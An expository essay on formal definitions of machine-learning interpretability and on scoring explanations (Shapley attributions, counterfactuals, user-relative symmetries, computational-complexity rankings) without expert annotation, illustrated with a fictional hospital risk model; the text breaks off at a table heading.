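# Defining Interpretability Formally and Scoring Explanations Without Expert Annotation

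## What is an explanation of a model, and what does it mean to score one without experts?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. An explanation is any output meant to produce that understanding, such as a heatmap over an X-ray, a list of the factors behind a risk score or a paragraph of text. Both concepts depend on what "understandable" means, and Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, object that definitions of this type leave the word undefined.

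Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the demand for explanations comes from goals that nobody has fully written down. Their clinical example is a system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. A doctor who can see the model's reasons might notice the omission, depending on how good the explanation is. Clinicians are the obvious judges of that, but their time is scarce and expensive, so researchers look for scores that a computer can calculate.

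Some models need no separate explanation, because a clinician can read them directly. Markus and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that Caruana and co-workers built as a sum of separate effects, one for each factor or pair of factors. By inspecting these effects, the team found that asthma lowered the model's predicted risk of death, an error they could then correct. A deep neural network cannot be read this way, so researchers add a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure generates after the model is built.

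Markus and colleagues hold that when a model is built to be understood, its explanations are accurate by design. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) instead treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test like any other. They point to attention, the weights many language models use to combine parts of their input. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation. The two positions are compatible for a decision tree small enough to read in full, since reading it leaves nothing out, but attention weights are only one part of a much larger computation.

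### One patient, several explanations

The following model is fictional and small enough to check by hand. It estimates a hospital patient's risk of deterioration from three findings: high blood lactate (L), low blood pressure (B) and confusion (A).

| Findings present | none | L | B | A | L, B | L, A | B, A | L, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

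A patient arrives with all three findings, and the model gives a risk of 0.90. Why so high?

A feature attribution assigns one number to each finding, but there is more than one way to calculate these numbers. One way is to start from a patient with no findings and add each finding alone. Lactate then adds 0.60 to the risk, low blood pressure 0.55 and confusion 0.20, so lactate looks most important. Another way is to start from the actual patient and remove one finding at a time. Removing confusion lowers the risk by 0.18, while removing either lactate or low blood pressure lowers it by only 0.05, so confusion looks most important. The results differ because lactate and low blood pressure largely substitute for each other in this model, so either one raises the risk almost as much as both together.

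The Shapley value averages a finding's credit over every possible order of adding the findings one at a time, where the credit is the change in risk when that finding is added. It comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it the basis of SHAP, a widely used attribution method.

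| Order of arrival | L adds | B adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, B, A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| L, A, B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B, L, A | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| B, A, L | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| A, L, B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A, B, L | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.320 | 0.295 | 0.185 |

In the first row, for example, lactate takes the risk from 0.10 to 0.70, blood pressure from 0.70 to 0.72 and confusion from 0.72 to 0.90. The three averages sum to 0.80, which is exactly the gap between this patient's risk and the risk of a patient with no findings. Written as a formula for n findings, the value of finding i is

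φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other findings, |S| is the number of findings in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the findings in S are present. Thirty findings would require about a billion model outputs, so in practice software estimates the values, for instance by sampling combinations of features, one of the strategies that *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews.

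A selected rationale gives the part of the input that mattered, without numbers. Here it might be "lactate and low blood pressure", the two findings with the largest attributions. A counterfactual describes the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. Suppose the ward sounds an alarm at a risk of 0.80. Without confusion, the risk would be 0.72 and the alarm would not sound. If just one of the other two findings were removed, the risk would be 0.85 and the alarm would still sound. The counterfactual is therefore the removal of confusion, even though confusion has the smallest Shapley value. Both explanations describe the model correctly, but they answer different questions, so a score that suits one may be meaningless for the other.

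When an input can be changed in many ways, a computer has to search for the counterfactual. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines the search as finding the altered input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). In this formula, f is the model, y′ is the desired output, d measures the size of the change from the real input x to x′, and λ is the weight on reaching y′. Markus and colleagues cite a diabetes example in which such a search found that the patient's risk score would have been 0.51 if their two-hour serum insulin had been 154.3.

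Three more forms of explanation are common in medicine. A heatmap is a feature attribution over an image, shown in colour instead of numbers. A concept explanation uses concepts a person would name, such as an enlarged heart, instead of pixels, and estimates how much each one affected the prediction. A written rationale gives the reasons in sentences.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

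An explanation can be good in at least three ways. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how reasonable a domain expert would find it. Usefulness is how much it helps a person do a given task better.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using methods similar to those of several published detectors. The positive images came from journal figures and websites and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so a network could separate the two groups by recognising an image's source, without using any information from the lungs. The team's heatmaps frequently highlighted laterality markers, the small labels that tell left from right on a radiograph, whose style differed between the sources. The researchers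 tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size.

A radiologist would call a heatmap centred on a marker absurd, so its plausibility is very low. On this point it was nonetheless faithful, as the swaps confirmed. Its usefulness depends on the task. It does nothing for a doctor looking for signs of infection, but it gives a hospital a good reason not to buy the model. (That is an inference from the case; DeGrave and colleagues ran no trial with clinicians.)

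The hospital where a radiograph was taken can be a very strong cue for pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found pneumonia in 34.2% of radiographs from one New York hospital and in 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network they trained to identify the hospital was right on 99.95% of the NIH images, and its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Because these heatmaps come from the hospital-identifying network, they show that the cue was available, but not that a pneumonia model used it.

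The reverse failure, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a second component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text to accompany the model's decision. The text reads well, but nothing ensures that it reflects what the model did. They consider a judge who relies on such a text when weighing a prediction of reoffending, and suggest that this kind of explanation may be the worst case. Large language models raise the same problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their explanations of their own answers can be fluent and persuasive while missing the computation behind them.

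An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions when punctuation is highlighted and would make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents the model.

### Evaluation with and without people

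Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with and without the explanation. It is the most expensive level and gives the strongest evidence. Human-grounded evaluation has lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal definition, such as "fewer features is better", instead of people. This level includes proxy metrics, which are scores that a computer calculates in place of a human judgement or outcome that is expensive to measure.

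Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the proxies used at the third level most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the kind of model or explanation in question is interpretable. Such experiments are uncommon. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in five tested with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a far lower figure, 128 papers out of 18,254, or 0.7%. They searched only titles and abstracts for signs of human testing, so they must have missed studies described only in the body of a paper. Their figure is best read as a minimum, though they note that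 even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Human evaluation is somewhat more common in medical work. Among 61 studies in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, 28 reported some review of the explanations by clinicians or other experts.

In medicine, the third level is legitimate for scoring an explanation's faithfulness, but not its usefulness. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that comparison with a reference dataset cannot work in this field, because an explanation's success depends on the user and the setting. Their argument is sound for usefulness. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration likewise conclude that only a study with medical professionals can assess usefulness, while existing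 data suffice for faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. When clinicians rate an explanation, they are measuring its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

"Without experts" can also mean several things. Some metrics need no expert at any stage. For example, we need only the model to measure that the risk falls from 0.90 to 0.72 when we delete confusion from the fictional patient's record. *Explainability in action* uses only such metrics, including simplicity and robustness, to compare explanations of health-care models, and leaves involving clinicians to future work.

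Other metrics need no new expert annotation because they reuse labels that experts made for another purpose, such as outlines of disease on X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, took 520 findings that radiologists had outlined and checked whether the hottest point of a heatmap fell inside the outline. For the better of their two networks it did so 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists marking a single point. Simulation can also supply the labels. Lago and colleagues used 150 synthetic mammograms in which the position of every lesion was known.

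Overlap with an outline measures plausibility, and the COVID heatmap centred on a marker would score zero. A plausible heatmap does not mean the prediction is right. Chapagai and colleagues also computed how concentrated each heatmap was on the chest, dividing the share of the attribution inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. At the hospital that supplied the training data, this ratio separated the same network's correct alarms from its false ones no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is guessing). The distance between the model's output and its alarm threshold, which can be computed without a heatmap, separated them better (0.646).

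A third option is to calibrate a metric once on a small set of expert ratings. Ten clinicians might rate a hundred explanations, and researchers could then fit a formula to those ratings and use it to score the next hundred thousand. This meets Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition on a small scale. The formula reflects whatever the ten clinicians valued, and it may fail on patients or explanations unlike those they saw.

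Checking any of these metrics against people requires a measure of agreement. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Spearman's version uses only the rank order. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters put items in the same category beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more raters. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had four people screen papers for their review, and let one of them continue alone only after the four had passed 0.8.

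## Can interpretability be defined by what a particular user can do with the model?

Many definitions of interpretability refer to a person who understands the model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) compares several influential ones. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. For Miller (2019), a model is more interpretable the better an observer can grasp what caused its decision. Biran and Cotton (2017) require that a human can understand the system's operations. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) adds a definition from Murdoch and co-workers (2019), who want a person to be able to mentally simulate the model's whole decision process.

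Lipton (2018) doubted that "interpretability" has a single meaning. Räz (2024) explains in *ML interpretability* that Lipton separated several properties that people mix together. Two of them are simulatability, where a person can work out the output from the input, and decomposability, where each part of the model has its own meaning.

None of these definitions specifies who the user is, what the user has to do, or how well they have to do it. These choices matter even for the fictional model with three findings, which are high lactate (L), low blood pressure (B) and confusion (A). Suppose a nurse learns one rule, that the alarm sounds if the patient is confused and has at least one of the other two findings. The rule is right for all eight combinations, because only those patients reach the alarm threshold of 0.80. The nurse therefore succeeds if the task is to predict the alarm, but not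 if it is to predict the risk, because the rule does not distinguish a patient at 0.10 from one at 0.72.

### Measuring what the user gains

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, define interpretability by how much a user improves at a task. A "procedure" here is anything that passes information to the user, such as an explanation method. It is δ-interpretable (delta-interpretable) if

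e(M(I)) ≤ δ · e(M),

where M is the user beforehand, I is the information, M(I) is the user afterwards, and e is the expected error on the task. If a doctor misjudges 20 patients in 100 before seeing the explanations and 15 in 100 afterwards, δ is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. A smaller δ is better, and a δ above 1 means that the user got worse. In an extended version of the paper, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, compare the procedure to a teacher whose pupil takes the same test before and after a lesson.

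The user must also keep reasoning in the same general way. If the user can only add up weighted factors, the procedure may change the weights or suggest other factors, but it may not rely on interactions between factors. An explanation therefore gets no credit if the user cannot take it in.

A good argument for measuring performance is that an observer cannot see what a user understands, so the only evidence that the user has learned something is a change in what they can do. Dhurandhar and colleagues add that without a link to some task, any statement could count as an explanation of anything else.

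The user does not have to be human. In the main example from Dhurandhar and colleagues, no person took part, and the user was a simple linear model that predicted patients' future health costs from 32 groups of diagnoses. Its average error was 103.64% of the mean cost, compared with 96.52% for a complex model that used 264 groups. A selection procedure then gave the simple model 19 of the finer groups, and its error fell to 95.83%. The ratio of the new error to the old, δ, is 95.83 / 103.64, or 0.925. Adding 19 variables stretches the condition that the user must stay the same kind of reasoner. Dhurandhar and colleagues concede that the model became more complex in the technical sense, but argue that experts could still understand it.

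They also apply the definition to a study by Lakkaraju and co-workers (2016), in which 47 students used rules connecting symptoms to diseases to judge whether patients had a certain disease. The students answered 97% of the questions correctly when the rules formed a decision set (separate if-then rules) and 82% when they formed a decision list (a chain of if-then-else rules). Assuming that the students started at 50%, the accuracy of guessing, δ is 0.03 / 0.50 = 0.06 for the set and 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36 for the list.

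However, the students' questions were about diseases, which exposes a gap in the definition. Suppose the doctor who misjudged 20 patients in 100 attends a lecture on sepsis and then misjudges 15. The lecture has a δ of 0.75, although it contained nothing about the model. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept this consequence. Their general definition allows a procedure to act as an "oracle" that supplies useful information without access to any complex model.

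They also offer a narrower definition that requires the information to come from the complex model. This excludes the lecture, but a doctor can still learn medicine from a model without learning how the model works. For instance, a doctor who studies the patients with the highest scores might notice that confusion is a warning sign. Räz distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding something about the world *with* a model. When the error is in diagnosis, δ measures understanding with the model.

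Even a faithful explanation can fail this test. The COVID-19 detectors discussed earlier responded to the laterality markers on X-rays. A doctor who learned this and copied the detector would probably diagnose patients worse, so δ would exceed 1, even though the doctor would be better at predicting the detector's output.

The remedy is to count errors against the model's output instead of the patient's true condition, as one example in *TIP* does. In that example, Bastani and co-workers (2017) trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to detect type 2 diabetes from the records of 578 patients, then derived a single tree from it. An ordinary decision tree agreed with the forest 85% of the time and the derived tree 94%, so δ is 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4. *TIP* lists the user as a human, but both percentages describe trees. The definition allows this choice of error but doesn't require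 it, so a value of δ means little unless we know what counted as an error.

δ also means little without the starting error rate. A novice whose error rate falls from 50% to 3% has a δ of 0.06, while an expert whose rate falls from 4% to 3% has a δ of 0.75, although both now perform equally well.

A second number, γ (gamma), measures robustness. Suppose the doctor's error was 0.20 at the home hospital and 0.30 at another, a gap of 0.10. If the errors after the explanation are 0.15 and 0.23, the gap is 0.08, and γ is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to 0 when nobody ran a second test, so a 0 in those cases reflects the missing test rather than perfect robustness.

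### Predicting what the model will do

Barbiero and colleagues start from the model's behaviour instead of the user's success at a task. They call their definition inference equivariance. Imagine a square. At the top left is the patient's data as the model stores it, and at the top right is the model's output. Below each is its translation into the user's own terms. There are two ways to get from the top left to the bottom right:

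- run the model, then translate its output;
- translate the input, then let the user predict the result.

The model is interpretable to this user if, for every possible input, translating the model's output gives the same result as applying the user's mental model to the translated input. In symbols, τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every x, where m is the model, h is the user's mental model and τ (tau) is the translation.

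A patient has high lactate and low blood pressure but no confusion. The model receives (1, 1, 0) and produces 0.72, which translates to "no alarm". On the other route, the nurse reads "high lactate, low blood pressure, not confused", applies the rule about confusion and also predicts no alarm. The table repeats the check for every combination of findings and adds a student who expects an alarm whenever a patient has any two of them.

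| Findings present | Model's risk | Translated output | Nurse predicts | Student predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| L | 0.70 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| B | 0.65 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| A | 0.30 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| L, B | 0.72 | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| L, A | 0.85 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| B, A | 0.85 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
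| L, B, A | 0.90 | alarm | alarm | alarm |

The model is fully interpretable to the nurse. The student is wrong in one of the eight rows, which Barbiero and colleagues call partial interpretability and treat as a matter of degree. How often the student is wrong depends on how many patients match that row. If 30% of the patients on the ward have high lactate and low blood pressure without confusion, the student is wrong about 30% of the ward.

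This definition solves the problem raised by the sepsis lecture, because knowing more about sepsis counts only if it also makes the doctor better at predicting this particular model.

The result depends heavily on the translation. If we translate every output as "some level of risk", both routes agree for every model and every user. A claim of interpretability therefore has to specify which outputs the user must be able to tell apart.

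In the 2025 paper, Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some mental model will always make the two routes agree. That mental model may be far beyond the user in question. In the 2026 paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues therefore require that it belong to a set of mental models available to that user. They also conclude that predicting the output is essential but not enough, for three reasons:

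- A full check is usually impossible. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.
- Some translations are misleading even when the predictions match.
- A user can predict outputs correctly without understanding how the model produces them.

### Three further symmetries

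Barbiero and colleagues borrow the term "symmetry" from mathematics and physics, where it means a change that leaves some property intact. Inference equivariance is the first of their four symmetries, and each of the other three is meant to solve one of these problems.

To keep the check small, information invariance requires the model to reduce the input X to a much smaller summary Z that keeps everything relevant to the output Y. Formally, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, so once we know Z, the rest of X tells us nothing more about Y. In the fictional model, the alarm depends only on whether the patient is confused and whether at least one other finding is present, so these two yes-or-no answers shrink the table from eight rows to four. The exact risk can't be summarized this way, because lactate alone gives 0.70 and low blood pressure alone gives 0.65.

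The saving is much larger for images. If a network reduces an image to ten yes-or-no features, the table has 1,024 rows. The 2025 paper proves that a check can take fewer steps than the full table only if such a summary exists and the translation of its features is sound. But the small table omits the step from pixels to features. A radiologist may know exactly how the network combines "enlarged heart" with nine other features and still be unable to predict when it will detect an enlarged heart.

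Concept-closure invariance addresses misleading translations. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of terms T and a set of objects M, where M contains every object that all the terms in T describe, and T contains every term that describes all the objects in M. A translation is sound if the new term applies to the same objects. For example, "noir" is a sound French translation of "black", but "un" (one) is not.

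Suppose a software error swaps two of the fictional model's labels on the screen, so that high lactate appears as "low blood pressure" and vice versa. The nurse's rule treats these two findings identically, so every prediction of the alarm is still correct. The square holds for all eight combinations, but the nurse may treat a patient for the wrong problem. The 2025 paper discusses this kind of failure as a "reasoning shortcut". If several translations fit the data equally well, only additional information can identify the right one.

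In practice, that information usually consists of examples that people have labelled. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, learns from human labels to predict concepts that people have named, then calculates its output from those concepts alone. In medicine, those labels are a form of expert annotation, so this part of the definition still requires experts, but to label concepts rather than to judge explanations.

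Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of functions the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate it with a model whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is present. A student who can only add up weighted inputs cannot reproduce this, because the second input has to raise the output when the first is absent and lower it when the first is present. A researcher who can also apply a correction when both inputs are present can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

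A clinician who reasons only by adding up points, as many clinical scores do, can reason about the fictional model's alarm but not about its risk. Lactate raises the risk by 0.60 on its own but by only 0.07 when blood pressure is already low, so no fixed number of points can represent its effect. For the alarm, however, a score that gives confusion two points and the other findings one point each, with a threshold of three, is correct for all eight combinations.

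Barbiero and colleagues apply structural invariance strictly in medicine. They consider monotonicity, where more of a risk factor never lowers the risk, a critical requirement for medical risk scores, and they exclude unconstrained neural networks for this reason, however accurate they are. This seems to confuse what a user can understand with what a user would accept. The asthma effect in Caruana and co-workers' pneumonia model violated monotonicity, but the team found it because they could read the model. A definition that requires monotonicity would exclude this model, which is one of the best-known successes of interpretability.

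### The Standard Interpretable Model

The four symmetries describe an interpretable model but don't explain how to measure or build one. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure for both, which turns premises about the user into symmetries and then into constraints. A developer can penalise violations of the constraints during training or design the model so that it cannot violate them.

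The authors work this out for a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of deciding how far each term applies and limited time for calculation. For this user they need three symmetries instead of four:

- Whenever a change to the input makes a term apply more strongly according to the user, it must also apply more strongly according to the model.
- A change that leaves all the shared concepts the same must leave the output the same.
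- The model must combine the concepts in a way that the user can manage, such as a weighted sum.

Predicting the output is no longer a separate symmetry. A user study would instead test whether people can predict the model's output.

The main practical gain is that each constraint also serves as a score. The score for the second symmetry is

1 − ‖QcᵀQf‖² / r.

Qc contains the directions in which small changes to the input alter the concepts, Qf contains the directions in which small changes alter the output, and r is the number of directions in Qf. The double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the product. A score of 0 means that, for small changes to the input, the output changes only when the concepts do, and 1 is the worst possible score.

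Suppose a chest X-ray model has two inputs, the cloudiness of the lungs and the brightness of the laterality marker, and its output rises equally with both. The only concept it shares with the radiologist is cloudiness. Cloudiness has direction (1, 0) and the output has direction (1, 1)/√2. Their dot product is about 0.71, which squares to 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, meaning that half of the output's sensitivity comes from the marker's brightness, which is outside the radiologist's vocabulary.

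Barbiero and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5 for predictions with written reasoning, then applied this score. The violation was consistently above 0.8, so most of what drove the predictions lay outside the stated reasoning. They then tested Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 concepts learned from labels. Its violation fell below 0.1 once they included the 500 or so most active concepts. This is much better, but 500 concepts are too many for a person to keep in mind. When the researchers restricted the model to 16 concepts, its predictions depended only on those 16 but became less accurate.

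Another experiment, on the first symmetry, gives a reason for caution about replacing human labels with a model's. The researchers made a series of copies of an image, each redder than the last, and had three vision-language models compare them by redness. The rankings often deviated from the true order, and two of the models could change their answer when the images were swapped. The researchers corrected one of these models without retraining it, by matching each image to the nearest example in a series already sorted by redness. The correction worked perfectly, but it required knowing the correct order of that series in advance.

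The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The proposed solution adds a second component, the residual, which uses information the concepts miss and is trained so that it cannot influence the interpretable component. In a test with small language models, the version that used concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding the residual closed most of the gap. But with the residual switched off, the best combined model did about as poorly as the concepts-only version. The improvement came from the component the user cannot read, so in this test the trade-off persisted for the readable part.

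### Objections and replies

All these definitions depend on a description of the user, which is hard to obtain. In the paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues state that the properties of the user's mental models "are assumed to be given", and none of the experiments above measured them. Dhurandhar and colleagues had already noted that human complexity may be hard to characterise, which is one reason they let simple models stand in for people. They suggest limiting such a model to about seven pieces of information, a common estimate of what people can hold in memory, and add that experts may be able to handle more.

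*The Standard Interpretable Model* gives a partial answer by separating the choice of premises, which depends on the user and calls for user studies, from checking whether a model satisfies them, which a computer can do. The paper compares this to geometry, where different postulates lead to different but consistent systems. The separation is useful because it shows where people are indispensable. But if the premises describe real clinicians wrongly, we can't conclude anything about those clinicians from a perfect score.

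A second objection is that the definitions exclude feature attribution, the most common type of explanation in this field. The paper on symmetries lists it among the "disqualified approaches" because it works with the original inputs and does not guarantee a smaller summary. Barbiero and colleagues take a milder position in the 2025 paper, arguing that an explanation added afterwards requires two squares, one between the model and the explanation and another between the explanation and the user.

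With three findings, the check is small enough to do, but the two squares still reveal a problem. A user might treat the Shapley values of the patient with all three findings as points to add to the baseline of 0.10. For a patient with only lactate and confusion, that user would expect a risk of 0.10 + 0.320 + 0.185 = 0.605 and no alarm, but the model gives 0.85 and sounds the alarm. The user would make the same mistake about a patient with only low blood pressure and confusion.

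That is a strong reason not to use one patient's attributions to predict the model's behaviour for others, but a weaker reason to reject them altogether, since they are meant to explain a single prediction. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model*, the attribution methods LIME and SHAP, linear models and decision trees fail all three symmetries because they assume that the inputs already mean the same to the model and the user. That assumption is clearly false for pixels, but it may well be true for a hospital record with agreed definitions of fever or low blood pressure.

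Murphy (2023) raises the most general objection, that interpretability has no universal, mathematical definition and never will. Interpretability depends on the user and the task, and researchers have listed many desirable properties without agreeing on common principles. Barbiero and colleagues reply that this describes the current state of the field, not a permanent limit. They argue that a few symmetries can generate the listed properties, and that the mathematics already includes the dependence on the user. They leave open whether more symmetries will be needed.

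The two positions are closer than they appear, because Barbiero and colleagues offer a universal template that leaves the user to be specified, and Murphy argues that what is specified will always vary.

Räz gives another reason to doubt that there is a single scale, even for one narrow kind of interpretability. A model becomes harder to understand as it has more inputs, grows larger, responds more nonlinearly to a single input or combines its inputs in more complex ways. These factors do not reduce to one number. For example, a small decision tree may combine many inputs and remain readable because each step is only a yes-or-no question. A strict definition would need both a single scale and a principled cut-off. Yet Räz rejects the conclusion that interpretability is ill-defined, and compares it to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods, but we can still check whether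 a particular proof is acceptable.

### What a user-relative definition has to specify

A definition of this type becomes testable for a particular model and user once it specifies the following:

- who the user is, and what evidence shows which kinds of rule that user can apply;
- which output the user must predict, and how precisely;
- that an error is a mismatch with the model's output, with any improvement in diagnosis reported separately;
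- which patients count, in the proportions in which they occur;
- that the user's terms and the model's terms apply to the same patients;
- how well the user predicted the model before receiving the explanation.

For the fictional model, a complete claim might be that nurses who can add up a points score predict the alarm correctly for 95% of a year's admissions with the score, up from 70% without it, and that with the score they apply the same cut-offs for lactate and blood pressure as the model. A computer can calculate the 95% from hospital records if the nurses follow the score correctly. Researchers would have to test nurses to find out whether they do, and how well they predict the alarm without the score.

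## Can interpretability be defined without reference to a user?

Because users are hard to describe, an alternative is to define interpretability as a property of the model alone. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes that one type of model is more interpretable than another if answering questions about its decisions takes less computation. The paper examines whether common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, have a mathematical counterpart.

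### Three questions about a decision

Barceló and colleagues study models that turn yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no decision. The fictional model fits this description if we call a patient "high risk" whenever the model's output is at least 0.5. The output is below 0.5 only for patients with no findings (0.10) or confusion alone (0.30), so a patient is high risk exactly when they have high lactate, low blood pressure or both. A patient with all three findings is therefore high risk.

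The minimum change required is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the decision. For this patient it is two, because both lactate and blood pressure must return to normal.

A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Some researchers call it an abductive explanation. Formally, a set S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

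f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every z,

where the features in S keep the patient's values and all the others take their values from z, which can be any input. High lactate is a sufficient reason on its own, since the four combinations that include it have risks of 0.70, 0.72, 0.85 and 0.90. Low blood pressure is another, with risks of 0.65, 0.72, 0.85 and 0.90. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has one feature, but it is not unique. A program that reports only "high lactate" could mislead a doctor into thinking that normal lactate would make this patient low risk.

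Counting completions means fixing some features and counting how many ways of filling in the rest give a positive decision. If we know only that a patient is confused, the other two findings can be filled in four ways, three of which give a high-risk decision. If all four are equally likely, the probability of a high-risk decision is 75%.

### How hard the questions are

With three features, anyone can answer these questions from a table. Complexity theory describes how the work grows as the model gets larger, in the worst case. It sorts problems into classes:

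- Polynomial time: the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.
- NP: if the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, although finding it may take far longer. For example, to show that three changes can reverse a decision, it is enough to name them.
- coNP: the same, but for the answer no. One counterexample shows that a set of features is not a sufficient reason.
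- Σ₂ᵖ (sigma-two-p): problems that would be in NP if a computer could get instant answers to other NP problems. "Is there a sufficient reason with at most five features?" can be this hard, because even checking one candidate set may be a coNP problem.
- #P: problems that ask how many solutions there are, instead of whether there is one.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method can solve the complete problems of the last four classes, but nobody has proved it.

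Barceló and colleagues call one type of model strictly more c-interpretable (computationally interpretable) than another for a given question if answering that question belongs to a lower complexity class for the first type. They compared linear models, neural networks and decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
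|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a given sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three questions are easy to answer for linear models because each feature's weight shows how strongly it supports the decision. A computer can sort the features by that support and take the strongest first. Such questions are hard to answer for neural networks because a network can represent any logical formula, so answering them is as hard as answering the same questions about logical formulas in general.

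The results support the common belief that neural networks are the least interpretable of the three, but do not rank the other two. Linear models are better for finding the smallest sufficient reason, and decision diagrams are better for counting completions. The counting result depends on the linear model's weights, because counting takes polynomial time when they are small whole numbers, as in many clinical scores.

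The classes in the table cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use finer classes and some restrictions on the weights to show that networks with 6 layers are more c-interpretable than networks with 36. This result also depends on the unproved assumption that the finer classes differ.

### One decision or all decisions

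A global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the decision for every patient. In the fictional model, it consists of lactate and blood pressure. Once we know both, confusion makes no difference. Neither is enough alone; for example, a patient with normal lactate may be high or low risk.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) found that the ranking of linear models and decision diagrams reverses when the smallest sufficient reason has to be global.

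| Smallest sufficient reason | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
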